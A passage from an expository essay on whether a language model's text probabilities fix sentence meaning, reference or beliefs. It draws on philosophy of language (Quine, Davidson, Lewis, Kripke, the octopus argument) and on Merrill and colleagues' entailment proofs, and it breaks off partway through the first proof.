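# Whether a language model's output distribution fixes its semantics or its beliefs

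## Background: text probabilities, truth conditions and beliefs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "So long and thanks for", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, high for "all" and very low for "of". Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn these probabilities from vast amounts of human writing and generate text by sampling words according to them. Such probabilities raise two questions. The first is how far the probabilities with which people produce sentences fix the conditions under which those sentences are true. The second is whether anyone can recover what a language model believes from its output probabilities alone.

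For the question about language, suppose someone knows no English but has a perfect table of how often English speakers write each sentence and how often each sentence follows each of the others. The table might show that people who have written "John has two cats" hardly ever go on to write "John has a cat". Could this person work out that the first sentence can't be true unless the second is? Could they work out that either sentence is about cats?

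In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions (who married whom, who wrote which book) to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared among the samples, yet a small classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked it above every sampled wrong answer. If that ranking shows that the model had stored the fact, someone who saw only the 1,000 answers would have missed it.

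### How a model assigns a probability to a text

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate the arithmetic with a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and then, with "all" in place, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is the product, about 0.34. Carrying on in the same way gives the probability of a whole text $x_1 \dots x_n$:

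$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})\Big] \times P(\text{END} \mid x_1 \dots x_n)$$

The last factor, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) includes in its definition, is the probability that the text stops there. It distinguishes the probability that someone writes "John has two cats" and nothing more from the probability that someone writes a text that begins with that sentence. Proofs about entailment use both probabilities. The output distribution of a speaker or a model is the set of probabilities of every possible continuation of every possible text.

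Inside the model, a neural network turns the text so far into vectors of numbers, layer by layer. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the final step compactly. The network multiplies its last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

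$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\ell_{v'}}}, \qquad \ell = Uh$$

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities alone. The differences between them can, since $\ell_a - \ell_b = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$. These differences are useful for classifying text and getting answers to yes-or-no questions. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence by giving the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. One can do the same with YES and NO after a factual question. The difference between the two logits is called the logit margin.

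A model gets its initial probabilities from pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights over billions or trillions of tokens to lower the average of $-\log P$ on the actual next token. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the corpus to the model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two agree. A perfectly pretrained model would therefore match the corpus, and if the corpus were a fair sample of its writers, the model would match them too.

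### Speakers, pretrained models and chatbots

The "probability of a sentence" can refer to its probability under any of three distributions, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others.

There is the distribution that a population of speakers produces. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat it as an average over what people believe. A speaker with belief state $w$ produces the text $z$ with probability $p(z \mid w)$, and the population as a whole produces it with probability

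$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,[\,p(z \mid w)\,].$$

Their example is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago", which a legendary Viking is more likely to say than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The corpus includes the text but not the belief state behind it, so a model trained on the corpus has to learn without that information.

A pretrained model can estimate that distribution rather well. Kang and colleagues had pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions take over from the human in real conversations, then compared the results with what the humans had written. They used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on all three collections of conversations, and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. But MAUVE sorts texts into clusters and compares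 how much of each set falls into each cluster. A model could therefore score 0.97 and still assign badly wrong probabilities to particular rare sentences, and a test for entailment needs those probabilities.

Finally, there is the output distribution of the chatbot that people use. After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), then on human preferences between responses, then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Instruction tuning still consists of predicting text, though someone assembled that text for the purpose. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as reshaping the output distribution through reward signals. The final distribution therefore no longer estimates any body of writing. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) observe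 in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that rewards based on human judgments add information about successful communication that no raw corpus contains.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked one effect of this across the training stages of OLMo-2, all of which its developers released. They asked the model to pick options at random with stated probabilities and measured how far its choices strayed from the target, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The increase is not simply a result of more training. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining had a slightly lower error than the original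 (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.540. The pretrained models were not very good at sampling either, and failed on the harder targets.

So a theorem about what human text fixes is about the speakers' distribution. It applies to a pretrained model to the extent that the model estimates that distribution accurately, and it hardly applies to a chatbot. But we can ask the question about belief of any model, whatever its probabilities estimate. Gekhman and colleagues asked it of three instruction-tuned models.

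### Truth conditions, entailment and reference

Merrill and colleagues take their account of meaning from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to study meaning. Suppose there are only four ways the world could be, $w_0$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, where the subscript gives the number of cats John has. The sentence "John has at least two cats" is true in $w_2$ and $w_3$ and false in the other two, so its truth conditions are the set of worlds $\{w_2, w_3\}$.

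A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ when every world that makes $x$ true also makes $y$ true, so we can check entailment by comparing sets of worlds. "John has at least two cats" is true in $\{w_2, w_3\}$ and "John has at least one cat" is true in $\{w_1, w_2, w_3\}$, so the first sentence entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because John has only one cat in $w_1$. "John has more than one cat" has the same truth conditions as "John has at least two cats", since both are true in exactly the same worlds, but English speakers surely do not write them equally often. Text probabilities therefore reflect much besides truth conditions, and it is an open question whether they reflect truth conditions as well.

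Reference ties words to things. "John" picks out a particular man, and "cat" picks out the class of cats, which Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, calls the word's extension. Knowing what entails what requires much less, since a person could know every entailment among sentences about John's cats without any idea what a cat is.

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, argue that truth conditions, entailment and reference belong to what a speaker means on a particular occasion, and that a theory of what expressions mean in general need not account for them. They hold that speakers, rather than words, refer to things. In the right setting, for example, a speaker can use "The red cat is chasing a mouse" to describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. Cheng and Cotterell also target the speaker's intended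 meaning, which is harder to recover from text than the set of worlds in which a sentence is true.

The idea that text might carry meaning goes back to the distributional hypothesis of the 1950s, which holds that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments while "lawyer" shares only some of them, and concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Harris claimed only a correlation, and denied that the structure of language matches any independent structure of meaning one to one. The hypothesis is also associated with the British linguist J.R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show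 that Firth had a broader notion of context than Harris, since Firth's analysis began from the whole situation of speech, including objects and people who say nothing. A text corpus preserves Harris's kind of context but loses most of Firth's. Later sceptics have emphasised this loss, most famously with a thought experiment about an octopus that overhears messages on an undersea cable.

### What it takes to determine something

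The claim that the distribution determines the meaning can be strong or fairly weak. In the strongest version, exactly one candidate meaning fits the probabilities. Output probabilities determine logit margins in this way, since two models that agree on every probability must agree on every margin.

Often, several candidates fit the probabilities but differ only in a specific way. For example, the probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant. Researchers say that the logits are identifiable up to an equivalence, and whether that is enough depends on whether the difference matters. Similarly, Harris found that several systems can describe the sounds of a language equally well, and he saw no harm in this because each system can be mapped onto the others.

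With meaning the leftover difference may matter a great deal. Take a language that looks just like English except that "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" to cats. "John has at least two cats" still entails "John has at least one cat", because the number words do all the work. The full pattern of entailments would fix truth conditions only up to swaps of this kind. (Whether speakers of the swapped language would go on writing the same texts as English speakers is another matter. Their "cats" bark.)

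A distribution may determine something that nobody could in practice extract from a finite amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that checking entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often they occur would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences, it would take about $10^{17}$.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967, as Cheng and Cotterell recount, that a learner who hears an endless stream of grammatical sentences, and is never told which strings are ungrammatical, has no general guarantee of converging on the right grammar. The complete stream does fix the language, because the language is the set of sentences in it, but the learner has only ever heard a finite part. In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized exactly which classes of languages can be learned this way, and the classes generated by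 the expressive grammars that linguists propose for human languages are not among them. The task is more tractable if the learner estimates probabilities instead of drawing a sharp division between grammatical and ungrammatical strings, and language models belong to that line of work.

### What counts as output

"Output" is also ambiguous. At minimum, it means a single answer. If a model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.4, one sample will probably be YES and will not reveal the probability of NO. As Gekhman and colleagues note, the answer may also change with the wording of the question or the method for choosing tokens.

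Many samples are better, since their frequencies approximate the probabilities, but they often miss rare outputs. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across the targets they tested, the gap between the top two logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one, so even 20,000 samples would very likely not include the second option, whereas the probabilities would show it.

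Even a model's full probabilities on one prompt can mislead about what it would do on another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, but they had already told it the target. Their survey experiment is stronger evidence because the model had to supply the distribution itself. On 100 opinion questions, simulated respondents answering one at a time missed the real American results by 0.46 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the model's direct estimates of the spread of opinion missed by 0.22. Someone who had the model's probabilities on every prompt would have both the individual answers and the descriptions, but would still have to decide which of them shows what the model believes. That decision depends on what it takes for a model to have beliefs.

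Nobody has a written list of a model's probabilities for every prompt, and for many models outsiders cannot get all the probabilities for even one. Outsiders can use proprietary models only through an app or a programming interface; for GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues worked with the probabilities of the top twenty tokens. With open-weight models, whose developers publish the network's weights, anyone can compute every probability and read every hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues used open-weight models because they needed this access. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so correct answers that did not appear in 1,000 samples still had probabilities, which the researchers could compare with the classifier's ranking.

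## Philosophical arguments about whether use fixes truth conditions

Philosophers asked how far use fixes meaning long before language models existed. They usually imagined an investigator with more evidence than text, who can watch speakers, look at what they are looking at and ask them questions. If all of that evidence does not fix truth conditions, a probability distribution over text does not fix them either.

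### Radical translation and radical interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W.V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses "rabbit", then checks by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and a speaker who used the word for those parts would agree on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist would first have to translate "same", and could always translate it as "belongs to the same animal as".

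Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way people combine words narrows what each word could mean. Suppose people accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts and "white" to white things, they should accept it for both, because the foot is a white rabbit part. To keep the rabbit-part reading, an interpreter has to reinterpret "white" as well, as something like "part of a white animal". The speakers' behaviour doesn't rule this out, but Evans objected that the resulting theory no longer explains why people talk as they do. His reply therefore depends on a preference for better explanations, not on new data.

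Whether "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", "Gavagai!" is the right thing to say in the same situations. The example therefore casts doubt on whether use fixes reference, but not on whether it fixes the truth conditions of the whole sentence. Quine thought that the meanings of whole sentences were also indeterminate, especially theoretical ones, even given everything that speakers were disposed to say. He argued that all possible observations fail to settle which physical theory is true, so they also fail to settle which physical theory to attribute to a foreign speaker. Noam Chomsky answered that this is only the ordinary gap between evidence and theory, which linguistics shares with physics. Quine replied that there is a fact of the matter beyond the evidence in physics but not in translation, which assumes the point in dispute.

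Donald Davidson took the problem over from Quine and asked for truth conditions directly. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), his interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Kurt, for instance, holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. What Kurt holds true depends both on what his sentences mean and on what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The sentence might be true when it rains, with Kurt able to tell when it is raining, or true when the weather is dry, with Kurt wrong about the weather every time. Davidson chooses between such interpretations by the principle of charity, under which the interpreter picks the truth conditions that make speakers right, in the interpreter's own judgment, as often as is plausible.

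People are often wrong, so an interpreter shouldn't strain to make a medieval astronomer's statements come out true. Richard Grandy's amendment, also from 1973, was to attribute the beliefs one would expect of a person in the speaker's position, including mistaken ones. (Interpretationists about belief use much the same method to decide whether a language model believes anything.) Both versions require knowledge of the speaker's position, which a corpus doesn't record. Someone who has only text can require Kurt to be consistent but can't check the weather. They could use their own knowledge of the world to choose an interpretation that makes the most common statements about deserts true, but then that knowledge, rather than the probabilities, would break the tie.

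### Conventions, and sentences nobody utters

In "Languages and Language" (1975), David Lewis proposed an account of how use selects truth conditions. He defined a language as a function that assigns truth conditions to sentences. There are infinitely many such functions, and on his account a population uses a particular one, L, when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. Speakers are truthful in L if they try to utter sentences of L only when those sentences are true in L, and trusting in L if they tend to believe that what others utter is true in L. For Lewis, a convention, such as driving on the left, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity would have served as well. One of the proofs that entailment can be read from text probabilities also relies on an assumption close to truthfulness.

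People never utter most sentences. A variant of English could agree with ours on every sentence of up to 100,000 words and make every longer sentence true exactly when snow is green. English speakers never utter the longer sentences, so they never utter them falsely, and they count as truthful in both languages. Trust doesn't separate the two languages either. If someone did utter one of the longer sentences, the audience would suspect an attempt at a record and would be unlikely to believe what the sentence meant in English. John Hawthorne raised this problem, known as "meaning without use", for Lewis in 1990, and Stephen Schiffer pressed it too.

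Lewis conceded in his 1992 reply that the convention covers only the sentences people might actually use. A grammar that assigns the right truth conditions to those sentences then extends the language to the rest. Many grammars fit the used part, including one with a special clause about 100,000 words, but Lewis held that the correct extension comes from a "straight" grammar, not a "bent" one. Surely anyone would say the same about English. But truth conditions then depend partly on which ways of continuing a pattern are straight, and not on use alone. Schiffer explored a different remedy, which appeals to the mechanisms by which speakers process sentences and so also goes beyond what they say.

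### Permuting what words refer to

Lewis's account assigns truth conditions to whole sentences, but those truth conditions don't fix what each word refers to, as a small example shows.

Suppose the world contains only three animals, Tom, Rex and Polly. Tom and Rex are hungry, and Rex is chasing Tom. We can reinterpret the names so that "Tom" refers to Rex, "Rex" to Polly and "Polly" to Tom, and shift the predicates in the same way.

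| Expression | Ordinary reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Tom |
| "is hungry" | Tom, Rex | Rex, Polly |
| "chases" | Rex → Tom | Polly → Rex |

"Tom is hungry" is still true, because "Tom" now refers to Rex and "is hungry" now applies to Rex. "Polly is hungry" is still false. "Rex chases Tom" is still true, because it is now about Polly and Rex, and the shifted "chases" holds between them.

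So far this covers only one way the world could be, and truth conditions cover all of them. The trick works in every world if the predicates shift in every world. Let $I(n)$ be what the name $n$ refers to, $I_w(F)$ the set of things to which the predicate $F$ applies in world $w$, and $\pi$ the step round the circle. The shifted scheme is

$$I'(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad I'_w(F) = \{\pi(d) : d \in I_w(F)\}.$$

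Because $\pi$ never maps two animals to the same animal, $I'(n)$ belongs to $I'_w(F)$ exactly when $I(n)$ belongs to $I_w(F)$, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value in every world. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs because their parts do, and so do sentences with "something" or "everything", because $\pi$ only reshuffles the same three animals. Three animals can be reshuffled in six ways, so six schemes of reference give the same truth conditions.

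The earlier swap of "cat" and "dog" preserved entailments but changed truth conditions, because it left the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. Here the truth conditions also stay the same, and only reference changes.

Richard Jeffrey gave an early version of the argument in the 1960s, and Davidson used it in 1979. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, without changing the sentence's truth value in any possible world. Davidson compared schemes of reference to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature but are equally correct. In the terms used earlier, reference would be identifiable only up to a permutation, and Davidson thought the remaining difference did not matter.

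In 1983 Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real similarities between things, and that a better interpretation assigns more natural properties to predicates. Being hungry is a reasonable candidate for a natural property. A shifted interpretation could instead assign "hungry" a property that Rex has when Tom is hungry, Polly has when Rex is hungry, and Tom has when Polly is hungry. That property marks no real similarity. Naturalness would exclude most such permutations, though perhaps not one that swapped two exactly similar things in exactly similar surroundings.

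Another reply is that "Tom" refers to Tom because people's use of the name goes back, through a chain of speakers, to an occasion when someone named that animal. Putnam objected that "causes" is also a word, and a permutation can reinterpret it along with the rest. Lewis and Michael Devitt answered that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, whatever the word "causes" refers to. That answer seems right, but a text distribution contains neither causal chains nor natural properties, so both replies rely on facts outside the distribution to fix reference.

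### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein (1982) raises the problem for a single word. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, restate it and apply it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus:

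$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kripke's sceptic imagines a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The function "quus" gives the same result as addition for those numbers, but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. Every sum the person has done therefore fits both functions, and if they meant quus by "plus", the right answer to "68 plus 57" is 5. The sceptic doubts that anything in the person's past use made "plus" stand for addition, but does not doubt arithmetic itself.

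A natural response is that you were disposed to say 125 all along, even if nobody had asked. Barman and colleagues reply by asking how anyone knows that the disposition was for plus and not for quus. Their question is about what an observer can justifiably conclude, but a disposition could determine what you meant whether or not anyone knew about it. Kripke had stronger objections. People are disposed to make mistakes, so what they would say isn't always what they should say given what they mean, and some numbers are too large for anyone to be disposed to add.

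Barman and colleagues also consider a learner that guesses a universal statement is true and retracts the guess if it meets a counterexample, so it changes its mind at most once. They object that this procedure assumes the statement keeps the same meaning as examples accumulate, which is what the sceptic disputes. Kripke's own solution was that a speaker counts as meaning addition because a community continues to correct its members' sums. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a benchmark is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments.

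Their experiments make the puzzle concrete. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% right within that range and none right when the numbers had one or two more digits. Marking which digits line up in columns raised accuracy on those longer sums to 73%, but accuracy fell to 34% with three or four extra digits. They also gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a written step-by-step rule for addition. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but executed the rule correctly in only 24 of those.

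These were open-weight models without calculators, so the results are weak evidence about what the best current systems can do. They also don't support Kripke's sceptic, whose argument would apply equally to a model that added perfectly up to a million digits. Barman and colleagues grant that the failures may come partly from trouble representing long numerals. Still, their trained model's answers match addition fairly well up to 20 digits and not at all just beyond that, so one can ask whether a real system's "+" means addition, performed badly, or something else.

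### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, which is about language models, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither meaning nor conventional meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Those intents concern something outside language. Conventional meaning is what an expression keeps across contexts, and one must be able to test it for truth against a model of the world.

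Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller say it could not have picked out a coconut from a row of objects, however long it had listened.

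Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. Critics pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this but replied that a learner would need to know how to interpret a unit test, and that this knowledge already amounts to partial grounding.

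Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, separates Bender and Koller's thesis from their octopus story. He reads the story as an illustration of what form leaves out, rather than a test that a model could pass or fail. The story is much weaker as a prediction about behaviour, because the exchange is entirely text and nothing obvious prevents the octopus from learning the exact function from A's messages to B's replies. GPT-3's results also count against the prediction. Bender and Koller thought simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but Michael reports that GPT-3 answered their arithmetic questions correctly the same year and, with some careful prompting, produced reasonable advice about the bear.

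Michael also warns against treating falsehoods in a model's output as evidence of ignorance. A model trained to predict text learns what people write, and people are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk". An earlier model, BERT, filled the blank in "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird". BERT may lack the concept of negation, or it may have the facts but never have needed them for the task.

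The linguist Christopher Potts is more optimistic. Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* quotes him as seeing evidence that models are "inducing a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts", which would put them on the way to understanding. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to take this seriously: statistical analysis often recovers hidden variables that nobody recorded in the data. In one well-known model, the vector for "king" differs from the vector for "queen" in roughly the same way as "man" differs from "woman", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. So a model trained on form doesn't necessarily learn only about form. But mapping words to concepts does not yet connect them to objects in the world, and Grindrod grants that reference is the hard case.

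One could deny that meaning needs a link to the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, adopt the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that meaning consists in the inferences that language users treat as correct. On that view, the octopus overheard much more of what it needed to learn meaning. The standard difficulty is that many things can have the same structure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that the pattern that makes an "and" sentence true only when both its parts are true also describes an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on.

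### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that form doesn't determine reference but deny that form is all a model gets. Their example is Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved it. His claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence would pick up the name from the same source.

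This is the causal reply to the permutation argument, applied to language models. Whether it succeeds depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument. They do show that the octopus's lack of experience with coconuts doesn't settle the question. They describe Izzy, who is isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and becomes a fluent correspondent. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

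The defence does not support the view that probabilities fix meaning. If history fixes reference, two models with the same probabilities but different histories could produce words with different referents, or with none. Grindrod gives the example of a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words had never referred to anything. Such a model would presumably predict that language just as well. He concludes that next-word prediction gives a model no mental states about the world, but that its outputs can still have meaning because they belong to an existing practice of using English.

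### Intentions and occasions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they think the speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. Kripke made the same point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person's use of the name refers to the aardvark, even though a causal chain connects it to Napoleon.

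Their main example is a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have selected the meaning, even though her hearers would naturally take "bat" to mean a baseball bat. The argument then extends from ambiguous words to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and finally to all language, since any string of sounds could have meant anything. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing, and that we read meaning into those outputs as we might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence.

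The claim that models lack intentions is the weaker half of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word concerns mammals or sport. That is true of the vector that enters the network, but, as Grindrod explains, later layers adjust each word's vector to reflect the surrounding text, so that "bank" can differ between rivers and finance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better point is that even a vector used only for the mammal would still need something to connect it with mammals. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have the slight, inarticulate intention to speak as others do, and they warn against requiring more of models than of small children.

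If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a person and a machine could assign identical probabilities to every text, and only the person would mean anything by it. One way to avoid this conclusion is to argue, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) do in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, that a model's words can inherit meaning from the training text through a suitable causal chain, much as a photocopy's words do from the original. They require the process to be sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with the same statistics, training would have yielded the same weights and outputs, so the model is sensitive to the statistics and not to the meaning.

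The argument depends heavily on the assumption that speakers of two languages with different truth conditions could write the same texts. Suppose "It is raining" means in English* that the weather is dry. For its speakers to write the same texts as we do, they must be wrong or lying about the weather most of the time, or live somewhere with very different weather. Matching texts are easy to construct for a permutation of reference, which leaves truth conditions unchanged, but whether they are possible when truth conditions differ depends on how speakers choose what to say.

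Westera and Boleda assign truth conditions to what speakers mean, not to expressions, and think that a distribution can capture everything an expression means. Someone who says "Jack and Jill got married" usually means that they married each other. But the speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction, so the sentence itself can't mean that. Westera and Boleda also distinguish the concept of a cat, which involves fur and meowing, from the concept of the word "cat", which involves rhyming with "hat" and how people have used the word. In their view, word vectors model the concept of the word, and being the word "cat" doesn't entail being the word "animal".

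Defenders of formal semantics can accept the examples. On a view that goes back to the philosopher David Kaplan, the stable meaning of a sentence is a rule that takes a context and returns truth conditions. "I am hungry" has different truth conditions when different people say it, but the rule stays the same. This explains why "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat" practically whenever someone uses both literally. If only what speakers mean had truth conditions, that regularity would need another explanation. Westera and Boleda are right, though, that a distribution combines many occasions of use. Anyone who wants to derive truth conditions from it must either recover such a rule or treat the variation between contexts as noise.

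### Finite evidence and complete distributions

If someone had the complete output distribution of English speakers, the quus problem in its original form would disappear, because the distribution would include what people write after "68 + 57 =". Kripke's objection about mistakes would remain. For example, the table for the small model that failed beyond 20 digits would record all its answers to longer sums without marking them as errors. The octopus would also pass its test, although it still couldn't find a coconut. With B's probabilities for every possible message, it could sample a reply as good as B's own to the message about the bear.

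The objection that sentences can have meaning without use still applies in part to a complete table of text probabilities. The table would assign a probability to each 100,000-word sentence and to whatever people would write next, but they would mostly write that they couldn't follow the sentence. Quine's argument about whole sentences already assumes knowledge of every disposition to speak, so more data can't answer it. The interdependence of belief and meaning that Davidson described is a harder problem with text alone than it was for his interpreter, because even a complete table omits the speakers' surroundings, such as the weather. It gets easier only with assumptions about how truthful and well informed the speakers are. Objections based on speakers' intentions don't depend on the amount of text.

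The permutation argument still stands, but it concerns only reference. Putnam's Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss, is a case where truth conditions differ. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the stuff in its rivers, which its people call "water", has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on the two planets would write the same texts with the same probabilities. Yet "There is water in the glass" is true on Earth if the glass contains H₂O and on Twin Earth if it contains XYZ. Most entailments are the same on both planets, such as the one from "There is water in both glasses" to "There is water in the left glass", but a few differ. If water is H₂O in every possible world, as Kripke and Putnam came to hold, then on Earth "There is water in the glass" entails "There is hydrogen in the glass", and no text from before the discovery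 of hydrogen could show this.

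## Proofs that entailment can be read from text probabilities

Whether speakers of two languages with different truth conditions could write the same texts depends on how they choose what to say. Merrill and colleagues modeled that choice mathematically and set out to prove that, under each of their models, one sentence entails another exactly when a certain equation between text probabilities holds. The proof is sound for their simplest model, but in October 2023 the linguists Benjamin Spector and Emmanuel Chemla found a mistake in the proof for a more realistic one, and only half of that result still holds.

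### Worlds, speakers and texts

The set-up has a finite set of sentences and a countable set of possible worlds, and $[\![x]\!]$ is the set of worlds in which the sentence $x$ is true. A world $w$ is a speaker's belief state, a full description of how that speaker takes things to be, so a "truthful" speaker is sincere but may be wrong about the facts. The world prior $p(w)$ is the probability that a contributor to the corpus has belief state $w$. The only assumptions Merrill and colleagues make about this prior are that every world has positive probability and that every sentence is true in at least one world.

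The speaker model is the probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ that someone with belief state $w$, having said $x$, goes on to say $y$. Instead of a sentence, the speaker can also choose END, which stops the text and counts as true in every world. The probability that a text begins with $x$ and then $y$ is

$$p(xy) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, p(x \mid w)\, p(y \mid x, w).$$

Entailment is the relation $[\![x]\!] \subseteq [\![y]\!]$ between sets of worlds. A distributional relation, by contrast, involves only text probabilities, for instance "$x$ is more probable than $y$". An entailment isomorphism is a distributional relation $d$ that matches entailment exactly, so that for all sentences $x$ and $y$,

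$$[\![x]\!] \subseteq [\![y]\!] \iff d_p(x, y).$$

With such a relation in hand, anyone with a complete table of text probabilities could check any entailment by looking up numbers.

### Speakers who pick true sentences at random

At each step, a uniformly truthful speaker chooses either END or a sentence that is true in $w$, with equal probability for every option. If there are $n(w)$ options, including END, each has probability $1/n(w)$.

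**Theorem 1.** For uniformly truthful speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$.

For the proof, note that a speaker can say $x$ and then $y$ only in worlds where both are true, and can say $x$ twice in any world where $x$ is true. Each such world contributes $p(w)/n(w)^2$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

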